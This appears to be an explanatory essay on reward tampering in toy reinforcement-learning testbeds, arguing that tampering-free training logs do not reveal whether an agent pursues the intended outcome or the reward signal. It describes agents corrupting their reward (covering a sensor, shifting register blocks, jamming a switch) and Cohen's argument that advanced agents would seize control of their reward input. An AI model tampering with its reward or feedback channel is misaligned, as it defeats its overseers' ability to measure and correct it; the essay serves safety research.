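# What tampering-free behavior in toy testbeds fails to show about an agent's goals

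## What is tampering in a toy testbed, and what does a tampering-free run record?

A toy testbed is a small simulated world that researchers build to watch one kind of behavior with little else going on. Some testbeds in AI safety research let a learning agent get a high score either by doing the task its designer intended or by tampering, which means interfering with whatever produces the score. An agent that never tampers leaves a clean record. That record could come from an agent that cares about the task, from one that cares about the score but never came across a way to corrupt it, or from one that merely repeats a practised routine.

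### How the agents learn

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* divides the process into discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives a representation of its environment's state and takes one of the actions available there. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a real number, and faces a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent more often takes actions that led to high reward. In most of the experiments here, the policy comes from a neural network, and the training algorithm changes the network's parameters a little at a time.

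An agent's experience is usually divided into episodes. In each one, the world resets to a starting layout, the agent acts until the episode ends, and the sum of its rewards is its return. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a suite of such worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells. The agent occupies one cell and can move left, right, up or down, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps.

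An untrained agent has no information about which actions lead to reward, so it has to try some whose results it cannot predict. This is called exploration, and simple algorithms do it by moving at random. Leike and colleagues trained an algorithm named Rainbow. In most of their worlds, all of its moves were random at first, and the share had fallen to one in a hundred by 900,000 steps. Exploration matters for tampering because reward can only strengthen behavior that the agent has already produced.

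### Outcome, signal and tampering

In textbook reinforcement learning, the researcher uses the reward to judge how well the agent did, and the learning algorithm uses it to adjust the policy. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) separates these two uses, because an agent that can influence the reward it is trained on may raise that reward without doing any better. The *outcome* is the state of the world the designer wants, such as a diamond delivered to a goal area. The *signal* is the reading or reward number that is meant to measure the outcome and is used to train the agent. *Tampering* is changing the signal, or the process that produces it, without bringing about the outcome.

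Tampering differs from exploiting a badly written reward. In a boat race gridworld by Leike and colleagues, the designer wants the agent to complete laps, and the agent earns a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. An agent that steps back and forth on a single arrow tile earns just as much without completing a lap. The reward rule worked as written but didn't capture what the designer wanted. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call this reward gaming, and reserve "reward tampering" for an agent that changes the reward function.

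Kumar and colleagues express the same distinction through two assumptions that researchers usually leave unstated. Feedback is *accurate* if what the designer supplies represents what the designer wants, and *secure* if the agent receives what the designer supplies. Gaming exploits a failure of accuracy, and tampering exploits a failure of security. Their own testbed assumes accurate feedback, so only security can fail. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) groups misspecified rewards, faulty sensors and hijacked reward channels together as "corruption". This grouping suits that paper's question, which is how an agent could learn the right thing from wrong rewards, whatever made them wrong. It is less useful here because a boat that shuttles over one tile has followed the written rule exactly, and its behavior doesn't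 show what the agent would do if it could rewrite the rule.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a world described only by its states, actions and rewards contains no tampering. The designer has to specify which part of the world, such as a tile on a grid, is the scoring mechanism, and what conditions should hold for it to work. So a report that an agent tampered, or didn't, depends on the designer's labels as well as the agent's moves.

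### Three worlds where tampering is possible

**Rocks and diamonds.** In the gridworld of Everitt and colleagues, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. At each step the agent receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

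Each of the two multipliers, together written $\Theta_t$, has its own tile on the grid and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. The intended multipliers, $\Theta_*$, are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the agent cannot change them. Every step therefore has an observed reward $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, which the agent receives, and an intended reward $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, which only the experimenter records. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If the agent has set both multipliers to +1, the observed reward is 1 + 1 = 2.

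The multipliers also start out wrong. They reward rocks instead of diamonds, and they change to their intended values only when the agent walks over a tile that represents a user. Everitt and colleagues therefore count two things as tampering: stepping on the multiplier tiles, and walking around the user so that the correction never happens. The second is tampering by omission, since the agent keeps a faulty signal in place without having to touch anything. The policy that earns the most observed reward sets both multipliers to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

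A variant of this world keeps the reward rule fixed but lets the agent corrupt the rule's input. The agent sees only four nearby cells, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, and the fake moves with the agent, like a picture taped to a camera lens. With enough fakes in view, an agent standing by the goal area gets the maximum reward signal without delivering anything.

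**Tomato watering.** Leike and colleagues had built a similar world earlier. The agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their cells, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that *appear* watered. One cell contains a bucket, and when the agent steps into that cell, the bucket covers its head and it sees every tomato as watered. A hidden performance function, which the agent never observes, counts the tomatoes that really are watered. Leike and colleagues classify this world as a slightly different form of reward gaming. It is tampering by the definition above, because the bucket alters the process that produces the signal without watering the plants. Both algorithms they trained learned to collect high reward this way and did poorly on the hidden count.

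In the two gridworlds, the designer added special rules that let certain cells affect the signal. Kumar and colleagues wanted tampering to follow from the ordinary physics of the simulated world. Their testbed, REALab, is a three-dimensional simulation in which the agent moves around in first-person view and collects apples. All reward has to pass through a *register*, a physical object in the room that stores a number in its position.

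The main type of register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. To write a reward of 1, the simulation places the offset block one unit from the base block's original position. To read the reward, it measures from the base block's current position. If the agent moves the offset block, it changes only one reading, because the next write puts the block back. If it moves the base block 30 units in the right direction, every later reading is 30 too high, because writes still use the original position. The agent can move either block by pushing, carrying or throwing it, or by hitting it with another object. In one task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so moving a block can easily add more reward than all the apples combined.

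Kumar and colleagues also describe the general form of which all three worlds are cases. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and may submit a query $K_t$. The feedback provider answers with the true feedback $D_{t+1}=\delta(S_t,K_t)$, where $\delta$ is a function that the agent's designer has chosen. The agent receives

$$\tilde D_{t+1}=c(S_{t+1},K_t,D_{t+1}),$$

where $c$ is the corruption function. In ordinary reinforcement learning the query is simply the action taken, and $D$ is the reward for it. Where $c$ returns $D$ unchanged, the signal is sound. Tampering, in this notation, is steering the world into states where $c$ returns something else. In the tomato world $c$ replaces the count of watered plants with the count of all plants whenever the agent is in the bucket cell. In REALab it adds whatever distance the base block has moved. The idea goes back to the 2017 paper of Everitt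 and colleagues, whose example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor: in that one state $c$ returns the maximum reward, whatever the true reward is.

### What goes into the log

Because the researcher wrote the simulation, they can compute things the agent never sees. Three quantities matter for each episode. The *observed return* is the total of the signal. The *true return* is the total of what the designer wanted, which the researcher computes from the simulation's underlying state. The *size of the corruption* is the difference, at each step, between the feedback that went into the mechanism and the feedback that came out.

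None of these is enough on its own. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the trouble with observed return in their post, using an earlier version of rocks and diamonds in which the agent can push a word that determines what earns reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent soon learned to push the word and collect the more plentiful rocks. It earned more reward than an agent they had designed to avoid tampering, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. A low true return, on the other hand, may mean that the agent tampered, or only that it never learned to find its way around. Kumar and colleagues log register corruption to help separate those two cases.

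Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned this measure into a yes-or-no count by marking an episode as tampered if the gap between true and observed feedback exceeded 10.0 at any point. A standard agent, trained on what the registers showed, tampered by this criterion in 78% of episodes. For comparison, they trained another agent on the true rewards, so that moving a block could not earn it anything during training. It still crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes, presumably because blocks sometimes stood in its way. The threshold can also miss tampering. A small apple is worth 1, so an agent that moved a block just far enough to add 5 to every reading would multiply its signal several times over without being counted.

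These quantities record where the fruit and the blocks ended up and what number reached the learning algorithm, but they don't measure the agent's goal. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "principled way" to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback mechanism needs. An agent whose design contains no incentive to tamper can still corrupt a register through a random exploratory move, or because the environment corrupts registers by default. An agent can also do very well at its task while corrupting feedback that has no bearing on that task. They advise looking at corruption and true return together and comparing both with those of a baseline agent. This gives a better comparison of behavior, but it still doesn't show what either agent was trying to achieve.

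The training algorithm may not reveal the agent's goal either. Uesato and colleagues considered a closely related question, how to determine which function a learning algorithm optimizes, if any, given its full code. They found that even this can be subtle. Two versions of one of their algorithms learned from the same feedback function and differed only in a correction for how often each action's estimate was updated, yet they converged to different solutions. Knowing what feedback the agent received was therefore not enough to predict what it would end up doing, let alone why.

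The field's vocabulary can obscure the difference between an incentive to tamper and a trained policy's reasons for acting. When Everitt and colleagues write that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to tamper, they mean that it is able to tamper and that tampering would raise its observed reward. This describes the environment and the designer's objective, so it can be true before any agent has been trained. The log does not record whether a particular trained policy picks its actions *because* of their effect on the reward signal.

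### Three ways to a clean run

A tampering-free run records zero corruption at every step, apart from some noise in the physics, and its observed return equals its true return.

The world may have contained no opportunity to tamper. If we remove the bucket from the tomato world and change nothing else, every agent will produce a clean log, including one that would have spent the whole episode under the bucket.

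The agent may have had an opportunity to tamper and never found it. Kumar and colleagues initially placed the registers too far from the apples, and had to move them closer before their agents explored enough to learn about tampering.

The agent may also have found the opportunity and not used it. The agent that Everitt, Kumar and Hutter designed for the pushable-word world comes closest to this case. It chooses its actions by the current reward description, and by that standard it gains nothing from changing the description. It can still push the word by accident, so its training may well include tampering, but the design gives it no reason to push the word on purpose. When it leaves the word alone, its log has the same zeros as the log of an agent in a world where the word cannot be moved.

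## Why do coinciding rewards leave the agent's goal undetermined?

A training algorithm receives only part of what the experimenter logs, namely the agent's observations, its actions and the reward signal that followed. If the signal matched the outcome at every step, the algorithm received the same data it would have received if the outcome had been measured perfectly. Rewards that match in this way are called *coinciding rewards*.

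Several kinds of agent can leave a clean record. An *outcome-directed agent* picks actions for their expected effect on the outcome, while a *signal-directed agent* picks them for their expected effect on the signal. An agent with only a *routine* doesn't act for the sake of either.

### A world with a diamond and a switch

Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps, and fetching and delivering a diamond takes 5. A sensor in the goal area reads 1 on the step when a diamond arrives and 0 on every other step. An agent that wastes no moves delivers on steps 5 and 10, so the signal totals 2. The outcome, the number of diamonds delivered, is also 2.

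A switch behind a wall jams the sensor at 1. Without the wall, the agent could walk to the switch in 3 steps, press it on step 4, and collect a reading of 1 on each of steps 5 to 10, for a signal of 6. The outcome would be 0, because the six remaining steps are too few to walk back (3 steps) and make a delivery (5 steps).

| Trained agent | Signal, wall up | Outcome, wall up | Signal, wall down | Outcome, wall down |
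|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-directed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Signal-directed | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Routine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

While the wall stands, only deliveries move the sensor, so the signal-directed agent's best plan is to deliver diamonds. With the wall down it has a plan worth 6 instead of 2, and it heads for the switch, provided it can work out what the switch does. The outcome-directed agent stays away because the switch would cost it both diamonds. The routine also carries on delivering, but only because nothing in it responds to the change. (What real agents do when researchers open such a wall is a question for experiments.)

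Removing the wall separates the two goals only if tampering produces a higher signal than delivering diamonds. In an episode of 5 steps, the switch would produce a single reading of 1, the same as one delivery, so a signal-directed agent would have no reason to prefer it. Tampering can also come too late to give an advantage. Suppose the switch is also 3 steps from the goal area. An agent that delivers one diamond first can press the switch on step 9 and gain one jammed reading, for a signal of 2 and an outcome of 1. That signal is no higher than the agent would get without tampering.

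### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise concerns what goes into an update. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the network's parameters by a formula whose inputs are the current parameters, the collected episodes with their rewards, and some random numbers. The designer's intention is not among the inputs. If $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters after $k$ updates and $D_k$ for the episodes collected with them, then

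$$\theta_{k+1}=U\big(\theta_k,\,D_k,\,r(D_k)\big),$$

where $r(D_k)$ is the list of rewards for those episodes and $U$ is the update formula.

The second premise is that rewards coincide: on every step of every $D_k$, the signal equals the outcome.

A second training run could start with the same parameters and random numbers but give the algorithm the true outcome as its reward instead of the signal. Both runs would collect the same first batch of episodes with the same rewards, so the first update would be the same. The updated policies would then collect identical episodes, on which the two rewards are again equal. The same would hold for every later update, so training on the signal and training on the outcome would produce identical networks.

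This argument is close to a proof, but it concerns the reward used in training. Extending it to the trained agent's goal takes a further step. One possible setting of the parameters makes the network outcome-directed, and another makes it signal-directed. With the wall up, both agents deliver two diamonds and score 2, so selecting for higher scores does not favor either setting.

This last step does not show that training is equally likely to arrive at each setting. Training can change two networks that act alike in different ways, because each update also depends on how a network's internal computations produce its actions. Training might therefore drift toward one of the two. But the premises rule out that it did so because that agent did better at what the designer wanted, since both agents did equally well.

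The argument also depends on the rewards matching exactly. If the agent occasionally tampers by accident in an otherwise clean training run, the rewards differ in those episodes, and training somewhat favors the signal over the outcome because the algorithm receives only the signal. An agent that happens upon a working switch gets a reward of 6, and the update strengthens the moves that led there. No episode gives the agent more reward for choosing diamonds over a higher reading.

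### Strong and weak coincidence

The rewards can coincide in two ways. In the strong case, no policy available in the training world makes signal and outcome differ, so $J_{\text{signal}}(\pi)=J_{\text{outcome}}(\pi)$ for every available policy $\pi$, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$. A solid wall around the switch has this effect. In the weak case, some available policies would tamper, but none of the collected episodes contains tampering. For example, the wall might have a gap that the agent never went through.

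A small calculation brings out the difference. Suppose a policy goes through the gap and presses the switch with probability $p$, and otherwise delivers two diamonds. Then

$$J_{\text{signal}}=2(1-p)+6p=2+4p,\qquad J_{\text{outcome}}=2(1-p)=2-2p.$$

At $p=0$ both equal 2, but any increase in $p$ raises $J_{\text{signal}}$ and lowers the other. An algorithm with access to the exact $J_{\text{signal}}$ would therefore increase $p$. Actual algorithms estimate the effect of a change from sampled episodes, and if the agent never used the gap in those episodes, the estimate is the same for both rewards. A solid wall would keep the rewards in agreement for as long as it stood, but when the wall has a gap, they agree only in the sample, and a single episode in which the agent uses the gap can end that agreement.

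Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply a test for when two rewards can come apart. They treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results by the true reward. A pair of reward functions is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

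$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

By this definition, whether a signal is hackable depends on the environment and the set of policies, so inspecting the sensor alone can't show it. When the wall in the diamond world is solid, the signal and the outcome don't rank any two policies in opposite orders. When the wall has a gap, they do: "deliver twice" scores 2 on both the signal and the outcome, while "press the switch" scores 6 on the signal and 0 on the outcome.

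Their main result concerns whether a signal can differ from the outcome only in harmless ways. If the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them ranks all policies as equal. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction in which policies improve. Unless the two directions are the same, some change of policy raises expected return under one reward function and lowers it under the other.

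When an agent has a limited set of policies, a stand-in reward can differ from the true reward without doing harm. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, where every clean room is truly worth 1. A stand-in reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic can, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. A stand-in reward that is safe while an agent considers only a few plans can become unsafe when it considers more.

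*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a condition closer to weak coincidence. It defines a stand-in reward by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Optimizing the stand-in counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy gets less true reward than the base policy. If the delivery routine is the base policy in the diamond world, signal and outcome agree perfectly under it, but optimizing the signal can still lead to reward hacking. With the wall down, a policy that optimizes the signal ends with an outcome of 0, compared with 2 for the base policy.

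Weak coincidence can also end during training. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues in which the stand-in reward and the true reward at first rose together. Then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the stand-in kept rising. A researcher who stopped training just before the collapse would have seen both rewards rise steadily.

### What watching an agent can reveal about its reward

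Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty. It tries to extract an agent's reward function from its observed behavior, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the problem in 2000 and began by characterizing the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Some rewards in that set are easy to find. Martin's lecture notes, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward that is constant across all states explains any policy, and that a reward $R$ and its multiple $5R$ explain the same behavior. The ambiguity between $R$ and $5R$ is harmless, because agents that maximize them act the same way in every world. But an agent with a constant reward has no reason either to deliver diamonds or to stop, and is probably the closest this formalism comes to describing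 an agent that only follows a routine.

Harmful ambiguity is the kind that changes what the agent does somewhere else. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a way to tell it from the harmless kind. They write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for whatever someone wants to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient if

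$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

In the diamond world, let $f$ be an agent's behavior with a solid wall in place and $g$ its behavior with the wall gone. An agent that pursues the signal and one that pursues the outcome have the same $f$ but different $g$, so the condition fails. Running more episodes with the wall in place cannot change this.

Skalse and colleagues work out how much of an agent's reward function remains undetermined even with unlimited data. They consider an agent that tries every action with some probability and picks better actions more often. Its behavior is compatible with any rewards for steps it cannot reach, and so is a list of the exact return of every possible episode. This is another form of strong coincidence. If a solid wall blocks the way to the switch, the agent's behavior is compatible with any value it might place on pressing the switch.

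An agent that takes only optimal actions may skip states it could have reached. The rewards in those states can vary widely, but they can't be so high that a detour would have been better. In the example of the wall with a gap, an optimal agent that keeps delivering diamonds cannot value the switch above two deliveries, so it is not signal-directed. This inference requires the agent to be optimal. A trained agent that has never been through the gap may deliver diamonds simply because it has found nothing better.

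The same paper also considers changes to the environment. A step into a wall leaves the agent where it was, but once the wall is removed, the same step from the same cell takes the agent through. The reward for arriving on the far side never affected the training data, so a reward function learned from those data can assign it any value. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of data sources, the learned reward can take any value wherever the two environments respond differently to an action. The result assumes that rewards depend on where an action leads, as well as on the action and the starting state. It also suggests combining data from several environments as a remedy. For a toy testbed, the most useful second environment would be the same room with the wall open.

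A definition by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) covers all of these cases. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, they study how much an observer can learn about a human's goal by watching the human work with a robot. They put two goals in the same *behavior class* if the goals lead to the same choice probabilities after every history that could occur under any of the candidate goals. The observer can therefore learn at most which class the goal belongs to. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviors, the observer learns at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

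The paper concerns human goals, but its definition doesn't depend on that. With a solid wall in the diamond world, the outcome goal and the signal goal fall into the same class, so watching the agent can't show which one it has. Taking the wall down puts them in separate classes, at least for an agent that knows about the switch. A routine that delivers diamonds would still be in the same class as the outcome goal.

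Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also separate two reasons why an observer stays uncertain. Different goals may produce the same behavior, which they call aliasing, or different behaviors may produce trajectories that look alike because the world is noisy. In their simulations of random one-step worlds with five goals, the observer began with about 2.32 bits of uncertainty. On average, 1.69 bits remained unresolved because of noise and only 0.14 because of aliasing. The walled diamond world, by contrast, has no noise and complete aliasing. Running a testbed for longer can average out noise, but more episodes behind the wall would not reduce the aliasing.

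All of these results are about what someone can infer from data. They do not show that a trained network contains a reward function.

### When the agent itself cannot tell

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would itself be uncertain about its goal, as an observer is. Their agent learns about its goal from its observations, and they find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to indicate that something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them.

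In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always correctly measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The designers want an AI agent to raise that number. They point a camera at the box, run a program that recognizes the digits, and pass the result to the agent as its reward.

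The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. Under the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, and under the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit the past equally well. The ambiguity remains even though the magic box measures what people want perfectly, because its report still has to reach the agent through some physical channel.

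Cohen then gives the assumptions that lead from this ambiguity to tampering:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal model from the start.
4. Experiments that would separate the two models are cheap.
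5. It is possible for the agent to gain lasting control over what the camera sees.

The first and third assumptions make the agent treat both models as plausible, and the second and fourth give it a reason to test them. It could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, so the agent would discard the distal model. No experiment could rule out the other model instead, because anything that changes the reward has to pass through the camera first. Given the fifth assumption, the agent would then do best by taking control of the camera's input. Cohen's full argument extends to human extinction. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he counts six assumptions in the paper and sets out to assign a credence to each.

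In the diamond world, the distal model is that reward comes from delivered diamonds, and the proximal model is that it comes from sensor readings. Pressing the switch would test which model is right, but the wall makes that impossible. An agent that has not settled on either model would still deliver diamonds, because delivering them earns reward under both. This is a fourth kind of agent, in addition to the three in the table, and while the wall is up its record is as free of tampering as theirs. If the wall came down, it would have a reason to press the switch once to find out which model is right. It would lose at most two deliveries in one episode, and it could learn how to gain 4 extra units of signal in every later one.

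Agents in today's gridworlds probably don't fit this description. Cohen restricts the argument to very advanced agents, and he acknowledges in the interview that a policy for a narrow task could do well without reasoning about what it needs to accomplish. A small network that has learned to push diamonds around a grid may not represent any hypothesis about its reward, distal or proximal.

### Does the learner's inductive bias settle the matter?

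A natural objection is that every learner faces data that fit many hypotheses, and learners generalize anyway. A network trained to recognize dogs could in principle have learned "dog, except in photographs taken after next March", but nobody worries about this. Learners have an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes them prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. The network's architecture, starting parameters and update formula all contribute to it. If the bias favors simple hypotheses, and "deliver diamonds" is simpler than "keep the sensor at 1 by whatever means", the agent will turn out to be outcome-directed and the ambiguity will be only theoretical.

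Cohen accepts a version of this, so he treats his third assumption as one that may not hold. In an interview with Hear This Idea, he says it fails for a chess-playing agent. "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis about planet Earth and a computer there that simulates a chess game, so an agent that planned rationally would spend no time on the second. He expects the assumption to hold for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers. Such an agent already has the concepts that the proximal model uses, so the model adds little complexity. The same agent might satisfy or violate the assumption, depending on how its designers deliver the reward.

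Even in the diamond world, an appeal to simplicity could support any of the three agents. If the sensor reading is among the agent's inputs, the signal rule, "add up the readings", is simpler because it needs only one number, while the outcome rule, "count the delivered diamonds", needs some representation of diamonds, the goal area and arrival. If the agent sees only the grid, the outcome rule is simpler, because the signal rule becomes "count the delivered diamonds, unless someone has pressed the switch, in which case count the steps". And if every episode starts from the same layout, a fixed sequence of ten moves may be simpler than either rule, because it needs no concept of a diamond.

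The reply is right that something settles what the trained agent will do when the wall comes down, since its parameters are fixed. The equivalence argument shows only that this behavior cannot be inferred from the clean training run. Skalse and colleagues concede the same about their own setting, where the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias if the training world and the later world have very different reachable states. Reward inference has long relied on added assumptions to pick one reward out of many. The remedies in Martin's notes include a preference for sparse rewards and some kind of normalization, and the quality of the answer each gives depends on the assumption it adds.

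To rely on the bias, a researcher would have to know how often, over repeated runs, this training procedure produces a policy that tampers once tampering becomes possible, rather than an equally successful policy that does not. A general finding that neural networks tend to learn simple functions would not be enough until someone had shown which function is simpler for this network with these inputs. The evidence would also have to hold for the agent in question, not only for smaller agents trained in other worlds.

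Small details can matter here, as did the single correction that distinguishes Uesato and colleagues' two versions of one algorithm. Skalse and colleagues define hackability without assuming anything about the path that training takes because, they note, optimization in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are often highly stochastic.

A researcher could get the necessary knowledge by training many agents behind the wall, opening it, and counting how many go to the switch. If 90 out of 100 kept delivering diamonds, the researcher would have good reason to expect the same of the next agent trained the same way, though some of the 90 might be following a routine. Reading the new agent's training log would not strengthen that prediction, because agents of every kind leave a clean log. The log would add only that this agent had learned to deliver diamonds.

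Designers might also try to give the agent the right bias. In the interview, the hosts ask Cohen whether one could put a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. He answers that the agent could fit this into the proximal model by treating reward as what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. That would make the proximal model somewhat more complicated while leaving the distal model unchanged. He suggests that enough such corrections might give the agent "some huge inductive bias" against the proximal model, and he would like people to find out whether that is reasonable. They would have to look beyond the agent's ordinary training record, because it would be just as free of tampering if the attempt had failed.

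## How does limited exploration keep an agent from tampering?

If the wall in the diamond world has a gap, the agent might go through it and press the switch within a hundred episodes, or it might never do so. An agent that would tamper constantly after a few presses can therefore finish training without tampering, because it never happened to press the switch.

### From one attempt to a habit

Before training can make an agent tamper regularly, the agent has to take the tampering actions, usually by chance, and receive a higher signal as a result. The update then has to strengthen the actions that caused the higher signal, rather than others the agent took around the same time.

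A longer version of the diamond world shows how each step can fail. Suppose an episode lasts 14 steps, the agent can move in four directions, and the switch is at the end of a winding passage. Eight particular moves from the start take the agent down the passage and into the switch. The sensor then reads 1 on the six remaining steps, for a signal of 6. Delivering diamonds still gives a signal of 2, because a third delivery would need a fifteenth step.

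Many agents of this kind use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward to expect from action $a$ in state $s$. In the simple form that Uesato and colleagues use for agents that consider only immediate feedback, an observed signal $\tilde d$ changes the estimate to

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\tilde d,$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the estimates sit in a table, no other entry changes. An action that the agent never tries keeps its starting estimate for as long as training lasts.

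Pressing the switch once may not be enough to make the agent prefer it. If the whole trip to the switch counts as a single action with a starting estimate of 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first press raises the estimate to 0.6, and the next three raise it to 1.14, 1.63 and 2.06. If the estimate for delivering diamonds is already 2, the agent prefers the switch only after its fourth accidental press. Learning is even slower if the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each move and passes value back one move at a time. The first press then raises only the estimate for the eighth move, and the agent has to come back down the passage before the estimate for the seventh rises.

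### The odds of finding the switch by chance

An agent that moves completely at random makes the eight required moves with probability $(1/4)^8$, or 1 in 65,536. Over 10,000 episodes with one attempt each, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{65{,}536}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.14.$$

The chance of the four successes in the example above is only about 1 in 50,000.

The agent will probably learn to deliver diamonds first. A delivery takes five moves, so even if only one sequence works, a random agent finds it once in 1,024 attempts, which is 64 times as often as it finds the switch. Once the agent has learned the delivery route, it explores less. Suppose it now follows the route 90% of the time and picks a random direction the other 10%. Any particular move off the route then has probability $0.1\times\tfrac14=0.025$, and eight of them in a row have probability

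$$0.025^8\approx 1.5\times10^{-13}.$$

At that rate, the agent would need about 4.5 trillion episodes to have an even chance of pressing the switch once. The Rainbow agents in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds ended up exploring on 1% of moves, and exploring that rarely would lower the chance per attempt to about $1.5\times10^{-21}$.

These figures assume that each random move is independent of the others and equally likely to go in any direction. They also assume that attempts in different episodes are independent, and that nothing the agent learns between them makes it more or less likely to enter the passage. The calculation treats each episode as one attempt that starts on the first step, and it counts only one sequence of moves as successful, so it leaves out episodes in which the agent bumps into a wall and then continues to the switch. The second figure also assumes that at each of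 the eight moves, the learned policy favors a direction other than the one that leads to the switch.

Relaxing the last two assumptions makes the switch much easier to reach. If the switch stands in an open room, four cells up and four to the right, 70 different eight-move paths lead to it. A random agent then reaches it about once in 936 attempts and is almost certain to find it within 10,000 episodes. If the passage branches off the delivery route only at the eighth move, an agent that explores on 10% of moves makes each of the first seven with probability 0.925 and presses the switch about once in 69 episodes. The switch is always eight moves from the start, but the agent's chance of reaching it depends on how many of those moves its learned behavior already includes.

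### Behavior in the limit

Convergence theorems describe where a learning algorithm ends up after unlimited experience. Uesato and colleagues define an algorithm's convergence incentive by the policy it approaches in the limit, "setting aside questions of exploration and generalization". Their proof for a Q-learning agent uses a theorem that Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh had applied to ordinary Q-learning. Among its conditions are

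$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta_t=\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta_t^2<\infty,$$

where $\beta_t$ is the expected learning rate for a given estimate at time $t$. These have to hold for every state and action in the table. The second condition makes late updates small enough for the estimates to settle. The first ensures that the updates can eventually correct any starting estimate, however wrong.

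Uesato and colleagues meet the first condition by shrinking the learning rate in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on with each visit to a state. The sum of that series grows without limit only if the agent never stops visiting the state. After 1,000 visits the sum is about 7.5, and for a cell behind the gap it is 0 if the agent never enters that cell. A theorem that predicts tampering in the limit is therefore compatible with 10,000 or even 10 million episodes without tampering.

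Starting estimates can affect what an agent learns even in a world with only two states and two actions. In one such world, Uesato and colleagues gave the desired action an approval score of 1 and the other action a score of 0, but the second action led to a state that added 10 to the feedback. They trained 100 agents with an algorithm that incentivizes the desired action, starting each with random estimates. Of these, 95 favored the desired action more than 80% of the time. Agents that started with very unfavorable estimates explored too little to learn that this action was better.

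### The same learning rule in different rooms

Kumar and colleagues found that agents in REALab learned about tampering only if the blocks stood close enough to the apples. Agents could solve all the tasks built so far without learning that the blocks could be moved, or even that they existed. In several experiments, the researchers therefore had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples to tune the difficulty of tampering.

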